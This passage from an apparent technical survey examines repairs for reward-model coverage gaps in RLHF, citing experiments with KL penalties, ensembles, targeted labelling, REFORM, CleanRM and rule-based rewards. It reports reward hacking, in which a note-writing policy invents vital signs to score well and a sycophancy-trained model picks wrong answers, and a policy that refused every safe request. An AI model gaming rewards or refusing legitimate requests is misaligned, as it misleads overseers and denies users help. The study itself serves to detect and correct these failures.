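Anthropic's experience points to a drawback of the restrictions that NVIDIA and Amazon adopted. Leaving agent tasks out of RLHF avoids the risk that a reward model will score them inaccurately and push the policy in the wrong direction, but it also means the policy gets no direct feedback from RLHF on how to behave in them. Amazon trained its model on agent tasks in earlier stages, but those rewards mostly measured whether the model completed the task, and a model can complete a task in a way that people would object to.

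### Selection, controls and missing details

Developers decide which failures to investigate and publish, so these cases can't show how common such failures are. A developer has little reason to write about a gap in the reward model's data that caused no trouble. Some failures are also harder to find than others. A collapsed run attracts attention, and anyone can search for the word "goblin", but if a model gradually became less careful about drug interactions, there might be no single word to search for.

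Developers rarely run controls because repeating a large training run without the suspect reward is expensive. Amazon compared different sets of prompts but published no scores for the sets it rejected. OpenAI's two investigations relied mainly on records from models it had already trained. Lindsey describes a growing need for such investigations at Anthropic and notes that they often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

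Outsiders also rarely know what data a reward model was trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic don't list the categories in their preference data, so outsiders can't check whether a failure occurred in a category the data didn't cover. NVIDIA names the public datasets it used and describes how it made additional comparisons, but it doesn't identify the prompts that made its training collapse. Other researchers therefore can't reproduce the failure or measure how inaccurate the reward model's scores were.

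## Which repairs have been tested

A repair can also test an explanation of what went wrong. If a policy got worse because its reward model had no comparisons from some category, adding those comparisons should help more than adding the same number from other categories. It should also help more than a change that adds no information about the category, such as a stronger KL penalty or cleaner labels. Researchers have rarely run this test by withholding a category on purpose. Most have studied a related problem, in which the reward is too high for responses that the base policy rarely gives.

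### A stronger KL penalty or a shorter run

The simplest repair leaves the reward unchanged and limits how far the policy moves from the original model. Dandapanthula and colleagues measured how well this works in an experiment on sycophancy. The open language model Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions by choosing between a right and a wrong answer, after the user had tentatively suggested the wrong one. When given a short factual note, the model chose the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time. The reward came from the same model, instructed to favour agreement with the user. The researchers calculated the trained policy from the exact solution.

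The table shows the error rate at four strengths of the KL penalty. The last column applies the odds formula to a judge that scores the right answer 1 point higher.

| β | Errors with the faulty judge | Errors with a correct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 37.7% | 0.06% |
| 0.125 | 89.5% | 0.001% |

Raising β from 0.25 to 1 greatly reduces the damage from the faulty judge, but the error rate is still twice the base policy's. Where the judge is right, the same change multiplies the number of errors by about 20. The penalty applies equally to every prompt, so this increase affects all the covered categories. A developer who knew which category the judge got wrong could raise β only there, but could also remove that category's prompts, as NVIDIA and Amazon did.

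Stopping early has the same trade-off, and the developer also has to know when to stop. Yang and colleagues could tell when their medical policy had peaked only because they kept grading it with the stronger judge, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge. The same stopping point also applies to all questions. In a category where the reward is wrong from the start, the untrained policy may be best, while other categories are still improving.

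### Several reward models together

Averaging several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much it helps. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Averaging five reward models with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's variance, σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 0.6σ², and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5σ². In a test of four real judges, averaging reduced the variance about as much as 1.5 independent judges would. The true number could be above 1.5, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and random noise in that judge looks the same as an error that all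 four share.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors in a category those comparisons don't cover. For example, ten versions of the earlier three-feature reward model might all leave the weight on harm near zero. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed before reward-model training, although failures shared by every member remained.

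A more cautious version subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, usually a multiple of the spread between the models' scores. This approximates pessimism when a lack of evidence makes the models disagree. But suppose three reward models score the harmful answer about toxic waste at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and a refusal at −0.6, 0 and 0.6. The harmful answer's average is 3 points higher. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average widens that lead to 3.4, because the models disagree more about the refusal.

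Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the models share. If a response's true quality were higher by any amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Three high scores for the harmful answer are therefore as consistent with the answer being good as with all three models overrating it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires outside evidence, such as an expert's label.

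The main experiment used five judges and 120 mathematics word problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges' combined score was used to select one. Using the plain average led to a correct answer on 12 problems, compared with 9 for the single judge that had looked best beforehand. Discounting the average for uncertainty led to 13 correct answers, as did using the lowest of the five scores, but chance could easily explain a difference of one problem. Using five judges improved the success rate by 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge.

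Combining judges helped a little, and the discount added nothing measurable. But the researchers only used the judges to choose among existing answers, and didn't withhold any category from them. A pilot that trained policies had only three runs per method, too few to show a benefit or rule one out.

### Labelling what the trained policy writes

New labels can supply the outside evidence, if they are on the right responses. According to the envelope theorem, a developer should label responses that a policy trained on the faulty reward might produce. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on clinical notes:

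1. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, writes a note from the transcript of a visit to the doctor.
2. Qwen3-8B judges the note's completeness, giving 0 to 2 points for each of nine items, such as vital signs.
3. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for a physician, assesses eight notes for quality and invented findings.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the judge's instructions to fix the disagreements it finds in those eight notes.
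5. The researchers train the note-writing model with DPO on the corrected judge's rankings.

The original instructions gave points for documented vital signs without requiring that anyone had reported them. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented values, and the judge awarded it full marks.

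The researchers varied where the eight notes came from. Some came from the base policy and others from a policy already trained on the uncorrected judge, either sampled directly or reweighted to follow the envelope. The table shows results after 64 training updates, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.6 Terra also graded these notes.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
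|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy, for comparison | 0.651 | 1.6% | – |
| Base policy | 0.589 | 15.1% | 6.7 |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected judge | 0.680 | 0.5% | 3.6 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 2.1% | 4.6 |

With labels on the base policy's notes, the share of notes with several invented vital signs reached 19.8% after 128 updates, and quality fell to 0.563. In all three runs, quality ended below the untrained policy's, even though the original judge's average score had risen. This is unusually direct evidence that a faulty reward can make a policy worse than it was before training. The damage had not yet appeared after 32 updates, so stopping then would have avoided it, but the original judge's score gave no sign that training should stop.

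Labeling the trained policy's notes prevented this damage, but it did not clearly make them better than the untrained policy's notes. The differences in quality are small compared with the uncertainty.

In one run, the instructions written from the eight base-policy notes ruled out credit for invented numbers, but an unsupported claim usually only capped an item's score at 1 out of 2. Leaving out vital signs scored 0, so inventing them could still raise the score. The instructions written from the envelope notes gave 0 for invented numbers. The same difference appeared in all three runs. Better-placed labels therefore strengthened the penalty for a fault that the other labels had already exposed.

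An earlier version of the experiment, with different models and a single run, gave a similar result. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the share of notes with several invented vital signs from 0.8% to 22.1%. The share was 17.4% when the judge was corrected with labels on base-policy notes, and 0.2% when it was corrected with labels on envelope notes.

In the sycophancy experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues used 58 questions and replaced the judge's score with the correct one for each answer they labelled. With β = 0.25 and 256 randomly drawn labels, the error rate was 33.5% when the labelled answers came from the base policy, 4.8% when they came from the policy trained on the faulty judge, and 2.1% when they came from the envelope. The base policy answered correctly 97% of the time, so most of its labels went to answers that needed no correction. Labelling all 116 answers took an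 average of 450 draws from the envelope, 1,055 from the trained policy and over 14,000 from the base policy.

Both experiments hold the number of labels fixed and change only their location, which makes them good tests of the coverage explanation. However, the labels lacked a kind of response, while the prompts were of the same kind throughout, so neither experiment shows what happens when a reward model has never encountered a type of request. The sycophancy experiment also overstates the number of labels needed, because correcting one answer did not change the scores for other questions.

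Labelling the trained policy's responses can fail when some errors are much larger than others. In a simulation, the reward overrated four bad responses by different amounts. The policy trained on it concentrated on the most overrated one, so 64 labels on its responses left most of the damage from the other three. The same number of envelope labels removed nearly all of that damage. But sampling from the envelope can take a lot of computation. In one small simulated case, the simplest method would have needed about 240,000 draws for each accepted response.

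In the clinical experiment, the researchers set the envelope close to the trained policy, and the two methods chose the same note in 17 of 24 cases over three runs. The evidence from real training therefore mainly supports labelling the trained policy's responses. SHF-CAS, by contrast, draws its first round of cases from the base policy.

### Using a reward model to find its own errors

A developer can also search for errors with the reward model itself, before training a policy on it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a method called REFORM:

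1. Select the 5% of training comparisons that the reward model fits best, because earlier work suggests that they influence it most.
2. Have a policy trained on people's preferences write a new good response to each prompt. At each step, choose from its most likely next tokens the one that gives the lowest reward, with a term to keep the text fluent.
3. Have a policy trained on reversed preferences write a bad response, choosing tokens that give a high reward.
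4. Keep a new response if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the original response of the opposite kind.
5. Add these pairs to the data with the correct ranking, and train the reward model again.

As printed, the fluency term in the second step has the wrong sign and would favour unlikely tokens, which is probably a slip.

The researchers tested REFORM on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset, adding about 10% more comparisons to each. They then altered test responses by padding them, misspelling or repeating harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy than the originals, though they did slightly worse with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. These changes are small for tests with 512 comparisons each. Policies trained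 with PPO on the retrained BeaverTails reward model also produced less harmful responses than policies trained on the original, as rated by Google's Gemini.

REFORM can find kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, but it searches only the training prompts that the reward model already handles best. It also relies on the first policy's responses being good. If that policy writes harmful advice in a category it never learned, REFORM would train the reward model to score that advice higher. Pathmanathan and Huang note that people could label the new responses instead, which would reduce this risk.

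### Cleaner labels

Methods for noisy labels improve the data without adding a category. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) study responses labeled only as good or bad, where some of the labels are wrong. They use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong.

For each response, a network first estimates the probabilities that it would be labeled "bad" if it were good and "good" if it were bad. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar text. The matching uses optimal transport, which measures the least change needed to turn one set of examples into another. The reward model then learns from the noisy labels with a loss that uses the estimates to undo the errors on average.

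Suppose both kinds of error have a probability of 20%, and a response would have a loss of 0.2 with the label "good" and 1.7 with the label "bad". The corrected losses are

- for the label "good": (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.7) / 0.6 = −0.3
- for the label "bad": (0.8 × 1.7 − 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 2.2

If the response is actually good, it is labeled good 80% of the time and bad 20%. The average corrected loss is then 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.2, the same as with a correct label.

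Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM by flipping labels in three datasets and keeping 5% of the training data clean. On PKU-SafeRLHF, CleanRM explained 80% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 65% for ordinary training and 77% for the best competing method. They also used these reward models to train Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.794 for safety on HarmBench with CleanRM and 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model. They give no score for Qwen3-8B before this training, so it isn't clear whether the uncorrected reward model made it less safe.

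CleanRM would do little for a missing category, because its corrected loss still has no term for responses that nobody labelled. The proof that the method can recover the error rates also assumes trusted examples of both good and bad responses close to every response. Adding trusted labels about toxic waste wouldn't be enough, because the published algorithm uses trusted labels only to estimate error rates and trains the reward model on the noisy set.

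### Written rules and rubrics

A developer who knows what the reward model is missing can supply it as written rules. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an early method of this kind from OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, which deliberately included no unsafe requests. When a request called for a refusal, the reward model's scores did not separate good refusals from judgmental ones or from harmful answers.

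The researchers divided their safety policy into statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it refuses, that it contains a short apology or that it is judgmental. A language model estimated the probability pᵢ that each statement was true, and the total reward was

reward model's score + Σ wᵢ pᵢ.

The researchers chose the weights wᵢ so that the total score ranked synthetic responses in the order the safety policy required. For a dangerous request, a brief polite refusal had to score above a judgmental one, and both had to score above a harmful answer. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

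The table shows the researchers' own ratings of the trained policies, made without knowing which policy wrote each response. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

| Reward | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

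Human comparisons produced the safest policy, but rules had the best F1 because they led to far fewer needless refusals. The effect of supplying the missing category is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, classified 85.7% of responses as safe with the helpfulness reward, 95.2% with rules and 98.8% with human comparisons.

Both kinds of safety data helped, but these results don't show that leaving the category out had made the policy worse. Training on helpfulness alone made the policy safer than it was before reinforcement learning. The prompts for that run contained no unsafe requests, so the improvement spilled over from training on other requests. Mu and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety.

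A gap in the human comparisons did more damage. The first policy trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The researchers traced this to the comparison data, which included safe prompts but too few low-ranked refusals of them, so the reward model had little evidence that refusing was wrong. The policy in the table, trained on the corrected data, answered 84.7% of safe requests.

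Rules work only for problems someone has anticipated, and the experiment covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Rules also need a capable grader. The largest model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

Later methods give each prompt its own rubric. Yang and colleagues describe one that adds criteria to penalise known failures, which again requires someone to identify the failures first. Their own method, rubric dropout, avoids this by randomly removing a share of each prompt's criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to every response to a prompt, so the scores are comparable. Because the criteria change between steps, a template that satisfies only a few generic ones earns reward less reliably.

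Randomly dropping criteria can be less effective when several of them are similar. If three criteria all reward tidy structure and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout removes them as a group, which raises this to 50%, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores.

For the policy with 8 billion parameters, dropout of about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by about 2 percentage points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. It raised the peak scores by only 0.3 and 2.3 points, so it mainly reduced the decline after the peak. Well-timed early stopping would therefore have achieved much of the same benefit. Dropout also can't make the reward depend on something no criterion covers, such as whether medical advice is safe to follow.

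### Does the developer need to know what is missing?

Of these methods, only written rules require a developer to name the missing category in advance, though the others must meet different requirements to help with it.

| Repair | Must know the category? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty or early stopping | No | Willingness to give up improvement elsewhere |
| Several reward models | No | Models that make different errors in the category |
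| Labels on the trained policy's responses | No | Prompts from the category and a reliable labeller |
| REFORM | No | Prompts from the category in the training data and a policy that handles them well |
| CleanRM | No | Existing labels in the category, with trusted ones nearby |
| Written rules | Yes | A clear policy and a capable grader |
| Rubric dropout | No | A rubric that already includes the relevant criterion |

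Labelling the trained policy's responses is the most promising option when the developer doesn't know which category is missing from the reward model's training data, because the labels can both reveal an error and help correct it. But the prompts still have to be broad enough to include the missing category. If questions about toxic waste make up one prompt in 1,000, then labelling responses to 1,000 randomly chosen prompts will cover only one such question on average.
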